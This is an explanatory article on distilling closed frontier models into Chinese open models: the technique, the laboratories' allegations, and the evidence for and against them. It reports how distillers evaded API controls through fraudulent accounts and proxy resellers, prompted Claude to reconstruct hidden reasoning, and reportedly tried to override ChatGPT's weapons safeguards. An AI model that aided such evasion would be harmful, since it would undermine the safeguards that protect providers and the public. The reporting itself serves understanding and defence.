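# Restricting distillation from closed frontier models as a brake on open-model progress

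## What is distillation, and how could blocking it slow open models?

Distillation is the training of one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It has become controversial because a company can also buy answers from a competitor's model and train on them.

The teachers in dispute are closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The owner of a closed model keeps its weights secret, so outsiders can use it only through the owner's service. (Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour.) Programs reach closed models through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers. An open-weight model, or open model for short, is one whose weights anyone can download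 and run. In *Open Language Models*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for the rarer releases that also include the training data and code.

Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. They are not far behind the closed frontier; *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind it in early December 2026. The American firms that make closed models accuse these companies of training on those models' answers without permission, and are trying to stop them. If open models owe much of their progress to this training, blocking it should slow them down.

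### What a student can learn from

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. They worked with classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Ordinary training gives a classifier only the right label for each example, such as "BMW" for a picture of a BMW. But a trained classifier produces a probability for every class, and even the small probabilities are informative. It might give the BMW picture a small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. A student model trained on the full set of probabilities ("soft targets") learns which classes resemble each other as well as the right answer.

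The small probabilities are often too small to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them. A classifier computes a raw score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the "temperature", is normally 1. Take invented scores of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7, 0.25 and 0.005 per cent, and the student sees little except the right answer. At T = 5 they are about 70, 21 and 9 per cent, and the resemblance between cars and trucks becomes something the student can learn.

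On test images from a standard collection of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the big one's soft targets, it made 74. In another trial, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the big network assigned to images of other digits.

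Language models similarly compute a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in their vocabulary before picking the next one. Anyone who holds the weights can read all of these probabilities, while an API customer gets the generated text. For this reason, as Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation in the technical sense is not possible with closed models. People now use the word for something closer to synthetic data, where a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to predict them.

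Text is a poorer training signal than probabilities, but it works. DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models (Llama is Meta's open family) on text written by its R1 model, without using R1's probabilities. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, gives this as its example of the text-only method. The article also describes "on-policy" distillation, which developers can do with teachers they own. The student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, gives only one score for the whole attempt. In its report on Qwen3, Alibaba said that on-policy distillation took roughly a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and produced better results. Outsiders cannot do this with Claude or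 GPT, so a closed firm gets more from its own teacher than a competitor can get through the API.

### Four uses of a closed model's outputs

Training has two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers, and through reinforcement learning. A closed model's outputs can help at every stage, and an invented example can illustrate the four main ways to use them.

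Suppose a developer's program asks a closed model when a 240-litre tank, initially full, will be empty if a pump removes 15 litres a minute and a hose adds 3. The model replies that the tank loses 12 litres a minute, so it will be empty after 240 / 12 = 20 minutes. The program checks the final number, discards the exchange if it is wrong, and otherwise saves the question and reply. The simplest use of these records is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer's model (the student) learns to imitate the closed model (the teacher). The student reads the question, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the teacher's reply more probable, token by token. Formally, it minimises −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the reply and p is the student's probability.

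A developer may also want the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer. For the tank, the trace might contain a false start (240 divided by 15 is 16), the discovery that this ignores the hose, and a correction. Training on such traces gives a student examples of how to find and fix a mistake, which a tidy solution leaves out. Closed providers now mostly hide their models' traces or show only summaries, so distillers have looked for other ways to get the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

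The closed model can also act as a grader. The student makes several attempts at a task, the closed model scores each one, and reinforcement learning moves the student towards the high-scoring attempts. A few lines of code can grade the tank problem by checking for the number 20, but other tasks need a model to grade them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of translating an entire codebase into another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge whether every feature still works. The grader can also produce written explanations of its scores, which the student can train on. But a live training run needs a steady stream of grades, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a developer was very unlikely to run one through access scattered over many accounts.

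Finally, the developer can ask the teacher for new tasks, such as a thousand variations on the tank problem that add leaks and changing flow rates, each with a correct answer. The student then works out its own solutions and learns from those that reach the correct answer. The training data need not include any of the teacher's solutions, so hiding the reasoning trace does not prevent this use. Anthropic reports that distillers sought tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

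It is not always clear what counts as distillation. CNAS also includes data cleaning, in which a strong model removes errors and duplicates from a training set. Lambert says most distillation is routine work of this kind, which many different models can do.

### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

The dispute is about permission, and nobody in it objects to distillation itself. Anthropic says that frontier laboratories "routinely distill their own models" into cheaper versions for customers. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large AI developers, treats distillation as authorised when it happens within one company, or when the teacher is an open model whose licence allows it. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's owner has forbidden it, typically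 in the terms of service.

The forum and many others speak of "adversarial distillation", but the term's meaning varies. CNAS applies it only to work for a foreign adversary or for companies under an adversary's jurisdiction. That definition would exclude an American start-up that broke Anthropic's terms to train a rival to Claude, even though it too would have distilled a model without permission. Official usage, by contrast, can be too broad. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September, lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI released it as an open model under a permissive licence.

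Permitted and forbidden distillation differ legally and commercially, but the training procedure is the same, and a student model gains as much from an answer in either case. A ban therefore slows a developer only to the extent that its permitted teacher models are worse than the forbidden ones.

### Why some people want open models near the frontier

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to give their weights away. Three days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run short of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, points out that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it can spread further than Moonshot's capacity would allow. An interviewee told the German broadcaster DW that outside developers also help test and improve a model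 when it is open.

Open models attract users partly because they are cheaper. Bochinski (2026), in a programmer's blog post titled *The Kimi K3 Moment*, compared K3 with Claude on everyday coding and could not tell the results apart. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $10 and $50 for Anthropic's top model. The comparison is one person's impression, but *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reported that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared. A good open model limits what the leading AI company can charge and its power to refuse service, since nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

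The same reasoning applies to governments. Bochinski complained that the US government had held back a Claude model while an unrestricted Chinese model of similar quality was free to download. A memo from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American policy on distillation aims to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. People who share that worry see open models as protection against relying on one state.

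Others find the prospect alarming. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a world dominated by open models as "a dystopian hellscape", and Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the models they were distilled from. Both camps should agree that an open model restrains the leading companies only while it is a tolerable substitute for what they sell. Anything that widens the open-closed gap (the number of months by which the best open model trails the best closed one) therefore weakens the restraint.

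### The argument for the brake

The case for restricting distillation as a brake on open models needs four things to be true:

1. Open developers gain much from closed teachers.
2. The owners of closed models can close the channel.
3. The substitutes are poor.
4. Rivals do not reopen the channel.

Suppose closed teachers save an open developer six months, restrictions remove half of that benefit, and substitutes recover half of the loss. Restrictions then delay the developer by 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 months. These numbers are made up, and real gains will not scale so neatly, but they show why restrictions achieve little if closed teachers save little time, even with perfect enforcement, or if substitutes are nearly as good, even when closed teachers save a lot of time.

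Opinions differ widely on how much distillation helps. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of their campaigns. CNAS reasons similarly that competitive firms would not spend so much on something that was not worthwhile. Both inferences support the view that developers find closed teachers useful, but neither shows how many months they save. Lambert doubted in Interconnects that distillation was crucial. A teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, and large-scale reinforcement learning depends on attempts that the student generates itself. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from another Washington think tank, acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate borrowed progress from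 a developer's own, so the narrowing of the gap does not settle the matter either.

Blocking distillation is difficult because an API exists to give answers to strangers. Distillers buy access from proxy resellers, middlemen that hold many accounts and serve users whom the provider excludes. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that replaced each banned account with a new one. Lambert thought a complete block was nearly impossible, but partial restrictions could still slow open models if they made good data scarce or expensive enough. In one sign of this, sources told Reuters in November 2026 that better safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

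A developer that loses its closed teacher can turn to open ones, generate data with its own models, or pay human experts. Lambert describes API access as a way of getting more computing power, since the teacher's owner runs the machines that produce the data. A company short of chips will find that computing power hard to replace. CNAS adds that China's industry for expert-written data is underdeveloped, which would make the restriction more effective. But it also notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, the others can freely distil it from that developer's model, so one developer's access may be enough to supply the rest.

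OpenAI and Anthropic can police their own services, but they cannot make other firms do the same. After they tightened access, Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta instead, according to Reuters reporting in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Cloud companies that resell access to many developers' models have a weaker motive to help block distillation, because their business does not depend on any one model staying ahead. A firm can also lawfully give distillers a new source by publishing the weights of a strong model under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs.

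## What did OpenAI allege about DeepSeek, and what have laboratories reported since?

Most public information about unauthorised distillation comes from the companies that own the closed models. OpenAI made the first prominent accusation, against DeepSeek, in January 2025, but published almost no evidence. Anthropic has since published figures for individual companies, the largest being 151 million exchanges (each a request to a model and its answer) in three months. The accusations have become much more detailed, but outsiders still cannot check the records behind them.

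### The first accusation, January 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasoned step by step before answering. DeepSeek said it rivalled or beat leading American models on a range of tests at a fraction of the cost. On 27 January, technology stocks tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in value.

Two days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were already investigating. In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, and believed these people might have links to DeepSeek. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the activity could have broken OpenAI's terms of service, or the group could have been evading limits on how much data it could obtain.

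David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, was more definite, telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe it. His claim was probably not independent of OpenAI's, since Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported him as saying that the evidence was OpenAI's. OpenAI said that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". It also told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation, but the trade publication Data Center Dynamics noted that the company had provided no proof.

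If Microsoft's researchers were right, people connected with DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs in bulk. That would not prove that DeepSeek trained a model on those outputs, or that R1 learned to reason from them. Much of the later debate about R1 fails to separate these three claims.

### DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper after peer review. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, described a method by which a model learns to reason from its own attempts. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pre-training, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and the program rewarded the attempts that reached the right answer. The training procedure then compared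 each attempt with the rest of its group by computing

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. The model wrote all of this text itself, so the procedure needs no teacher.

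Guo and colleagues called the resulting model R1-Zero. During training, its score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, beginning with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.

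DeepSeek says that R1-Zero wrote those examples, though a closed teacher could have written them. In a longer version of the paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company explains that it kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had human annotators rewrite some of them in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more of them to match, and had people check the results. DeepSeek says its own V3 did the final polishing, but it identifies the model that imitated the annotators only as "an LLM".

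In the longer version, DeepSeek also says that it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. It adds that it did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated data in the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training.

This indirect exposure could have helped R1-Zero. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so reinforcement learning works only when the base model already succeeds some of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this initial ability to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pre-training text, some of which OpenAI's models may have written. But DeepSeek would not have needed an OpenAI account to collect that text, and OpenAI's current API restrictions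 would not have prevented DeepSeek from collecting it.

DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news report. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had seen no OpenAI examples. But other laboratories had tried to replicate DeepSeek's training method, and Tunstall thought their results showed that it was probably good enough to work without such examples.

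Tunstall's argument is strong evidence that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning, but it does not settle whether DeepSeek used any. DeepSeek has not published its training data, and its denials cover only reasoning examples and pre-training. R1 also reused the non-reasoning data from V3's fine-tuning, and neither denial explains where that data came from. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on OpenAI's answers to everyday questions without contradicting anything it told the referees. The denials also do not explain what Microsoft's researchers saw in autumn 2024. On how R1 learned to reason, though, DeepSeek has published a method that other laboratories could try, while OpenAI has published much less to support its suspicion.

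### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. OpenAI said it had detected new methods designed to get past its defences, and that distillation had persisted despite its attempts to stop it. Most of the activity came from China and some from Russia.

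The memo's evidence consists of OpenAI's own observations. An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers, which hide the origin of requests by passing them along. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, and that networks of unauthorised resellers were helping users evade its controls. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen Chinese model developers and university laboratories use its models in ways that would greatly help in building a competitor. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, OpenAI also pointed to possible efforts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons.

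None of these accounts of the memo gives the number of exchanges, a sample of the requests, or anything that connects particular outputs to a particular DeepSeek model. Without such details, the observations are hard to interpret. APIs are meant for collecting outputs automatically. Hiding the source of a request is more suspicious, but a DeepSeek engineer who only wanted help with code might have had to do the same. The memo is better evidence that DeepSeek's staff used OpenAI's models against OpenAI's wishes than that they trained on the outputs.

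It is also more relevant to DeepSeek's later work than to R1, since the methods that OpenAI described were new. Several readers nevertheless treated the older question of whether DeepSeek had used distillation to build R1 as settled. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In written testimony to the same committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". In its public statement of January 2025, OpenAI had said only that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models.

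### Anthropic's February report

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic published a count for each company, which OpenAI had not given. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the target of nearly all the public accusations until then, accounted for more than 150,000, or less than 1 per cent of the total.

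The companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on "agentic" coding, in which a model works through a long programming task by itself, and on the use of software tools. Moonshot sought those skills too, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek's requests covered reasoning in many subjects. It also asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria and to suggest acceptable ways to answer politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

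Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The fact that so many supposedly separate accounts switched together is stronger evidence than the speed, which proves little alone because many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the day it appears.

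### From millions of exchanges to hundreds of millions

The reported counts grew quickly. In a letter of June 2026, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, a company its February report had not mentioned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. The table compares the September counts with the earlier ones. The daily averages divide each September count by the number of days in its period, taking May to July as 92 days.

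| Company | February 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
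| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | no count | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | – | no count | – | – |

Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. It sought Claude's reasoning traces, especially for software engineering, long autonomous tasks, and "kernels", the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

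Z.ai's main interest was also in reasoning traces, but before the release of GLM 5.3 it turned to computer security. Its researchers used public databases of software flaws to write hacking exercises, had another American laboratory's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic reports that Z.ai had first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Z.ai's use of Claude mainly for grading suggests that a count from one laboratory can miss much of a campaign.

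Also, not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Z.ai over ten days in June, but in most of them Z.ai was using Claude to clean up text it had already distilled. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems, create reinforcement learning tasks and research new model designs. A company may gain a good deal from such engineering work without training a student model on Claude's answers.

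In other respects the counts may be too low, because they include only what Anthropic detected and leave out exchanges that a developer bought from someone else. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from apps and routing services that recorded what their users wrote. MiniMax set up its own proxy reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, so Anthropic believes its purpose is to harvest exchanges.

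The counts in the table are an unreliable measure of growth. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its entire February count. Some of that increase must be real, but Anthropic also improved its detection systems during the year and did not say what period the February figures covered. Alibaba's June and September counts may overlap, so adding them together could count some activity twice.

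### Customers' requests passed on to Claude

In the September report, Anthropic says that two Chinese companies answered some of their own customers with Claude. It says one of them, Moonshot, silently forwarded customers' Kimi requests to Claude, returned the answers as if Kimi had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. That is about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, which would not look unusual for one customer.

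DeepSeek was more selective. It forwarded requests from some users who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, which it recognised from text that those tools include in a request. Xiaomi instead answered customers with its own MiMo model and later ran the saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. Most of this began when a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect conversations. That is a guess about motive, since companies often offer free trials to attract users.

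Customers' requests are valuable to a distiller because they are real tasks, like those the student will meet in use, and nobody has to invent them. They may also be harder to detect, because requests from thousands of different people do not resemble the huge numbers of near-identical prompts, aimed at a narrow set of skills, that Anthropic had described in February as the typical sign of distillation.

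The customers lost control of their data. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company documents in the forwarded material, and concluded that forwarding it probably broke privacy laws and the companies' own terms. One user, who Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese military, was using what appeared to be Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of an individual. DeepSeek forwarded requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic could describe these cases only because the material had reached it, and these users presumably would not have chosen to send it to an American company.

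If the claim is correct, some comparisons between open and closed models may also be unreliable, because people who tried Kimi or DeepSeek through the company's own service during those weeks may sometimes have been judging Claude. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem, because a copy running on someone else's machine cannot forward anything to Anthropic without its operator's knowledge. Anthropic has not said what share of either company's traffic was affected, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

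### Reports from Google and OpenAI

Google published a warning about distillation in the same week as OpenAI's memo. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation by Chinese firms and judged it a breach of their terms of service. Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, described Anthropic's February report as the most detailed of the three. Mahmood also lists Elon Musk's xAI among the accusers.

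In September 2026 OpenAI gave its own account of users linked to Moonshot, so OpenAI and Anthropic have now each accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is some protection against one laboratory having misread its data, but the accusations are not fully independent. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and with cloud companies, and in some of its February cases it relied partly on what those partners had seen. If one laboratory wrongly connects a group of accounts with DeepSeek, the others may repeat the mistake.

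### How good is the evidence?

A distiller who buys access from a proxy reseller does not sign up under its own name, so the laboratories have to work out who is behind an account. Anthropic compares internet addresses, payment methods and metadata (technical information sent with each request). DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. In Moonshot's case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior employees. Anthropic checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans.

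Several of these clues could mislead on their own. For example, two unrelated customers of a reseller may appear to share a payment card because the reseller paid for both accounts. In the September report, some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic presents as evidence that Chinese companies use the same resellers. Because of this overlap, Anthropic cannot assign every exchange on an account to one company and has to sort individual requests, so the company names are probably more reliable than the exact counts.

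It can also be hard to tell what a request was for. Developers routinely compare their models with competitors', and a large test, like distillation, involves thousands of similar prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report could include a lot of testing, although requesting censored answers would be an odd way to compare models. Testing cannot plausibly explain 151 million exchanges from Alibaba.

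Training on a model's answers is the hardest part of distillation to establish from outside, but distillers have sometimes supplied the evidence. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor its training runs, so Anthropic could see what the requests were for. Anthropic also states without qualification that Alibaba trained three versions of Qwen on Claude's reasoning, though it has not publicly explained how it knows. It says only that Z.ai "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training.

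Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. In its February report, it used the campaigns to defend those restrictions, arguing that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends in significant part on American models and so does not show that the chip controls have failed. OpenAI has an interest too, since free Chinese models threaten its subscription business, and it sent its allegations to legislators. But the reports also embarrass the firms that publish them, because in each one the firm admits that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its controls.

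The laboratories could settle many of these doubts by letting an independent auditor examine their logs. Publishing the logs would expose customers' private data and help distillers avoid detection, but neither risk rules out a confidential audit. Researchers can also examine the open models without the accusers' help. Independent tests in August 2026 looked for traces of closed teacher models in them, but a trace alone cannot show whether it came from purchased answers or from the AI-written web pages that DeepSeek says it collected.

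Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that public information did not show how much it helped them. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so closely. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, went further, concluding from the February disclosures that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", though this is a modest claim if it means only that distillation contributed something.

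### The dispute over Kimi K3

The accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude to make Kimi K3 shows how difficult it is to connect a distillation campaign with a particular model. Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a post quoted by the Japanese technology site PC Watch that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop K3.

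Moonshot denied it. The Chinese government also objected, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. According to CSET's summary, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The second argument is a reason to think distillation is acceptable, but it doesn't show that Moonshot refrained from it.

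Anthropic's September report supports part of what Kratsios said. If its attribution is right, Moonshot was using Claude heavily in the weeks before K3 appeared, and was training on Claude's reasoning. But Anthropic does not name K3 as a model trained this way, though it does name the versions of Qwen that it says Alibaba trained on Claude. The Claude models it says Moonshot used are mostly from the Opus series, and its account of Moonshot's campaign does not mention Fable. The 23 million exchanges run to the end of July, so some took place after K3 was finished. Moonshot's denial is hard to believe if it means that the company did not distill Claude at all, but Anthropic has published nothing that disproves the narrower claim that K3 did not learn from Fable.

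## How much does a model gain from training on a stronger model's outputs?

The gain depends mostly on what the student model lacks. In controlled experiments, as few as 1,000 examples have taught a model to reason through hard mathematics problems. Distillation has been much less efficient at adding factual knowledge, and some students that were already well trained have gained nothing from it. Nearly all of these students are far smaller than the flagship models in the dispute, so the results are only a rough guide to what companies such as Alibaba or Moonshot gain.

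### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, many people in the technology industry believed that anyone could match ChatGPT by fine-tuning a small open model on its answers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed to have reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested the idea by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT dialogue, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

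But on standard tests of factual questions, programming and broad academic knowledge, the students were no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. Training on more dialogue did not help. The students had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13 per cent of the time, while the most heavily trained student did so 81 per cent of the time, about as often as ChatGPT itself on a second try. The crowd workers had apparently mistaken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

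Training on a stronger model's outputs worked better when the outputs targeted a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on the test from 20 to 27 per cent, compared with ChatGPT's 31. Training on general dialogues instead lowered it to 15. The targeted data closed about two-thirds of the gap, but only on one kind of question, and a developer would need a separate dataset for every other kind.

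Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model improved results far more than extra imitation data did. They concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that ability. They advised open developers to build better base models instead of copying ChatGPT. They acknowledged that better methods of collecting data might change the result, and within two years training on reasoning traces had changed it for mathematics and programming.

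### Training on reasoning traces

After training R1, DeepSeek used 800,000 samples of R1's output to fine-tune six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest then solved 28.9 per cent of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. GPT-4o, a much more expensive closed model that does not write long reasoning traces, solved 9.3 per cent.

DeepSeek also tested whether a student could learn as much without a teacher. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on R1's samples and another with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the results from *DeepSeek-R1*, along with those of s1, a student that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made from Alibaba's version of the same model, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions, and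 LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Alibaba's own | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| s1 | 1,000 traces from Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 samples from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
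| R1 | the teacher of the row above | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench, and DeepSeek notes that it also took much less computing power. This is the best evidence that training on a stronger model's outputs can help more than a developer's own efforts. But the result comes from a fairly small model and the reinforcement learning methods of early 2025. R1 scored higher than any of the models distilled from it, and its predecessor R1-Zero had reached 77.9 per cent on AIME by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model with 671 billion parameters.

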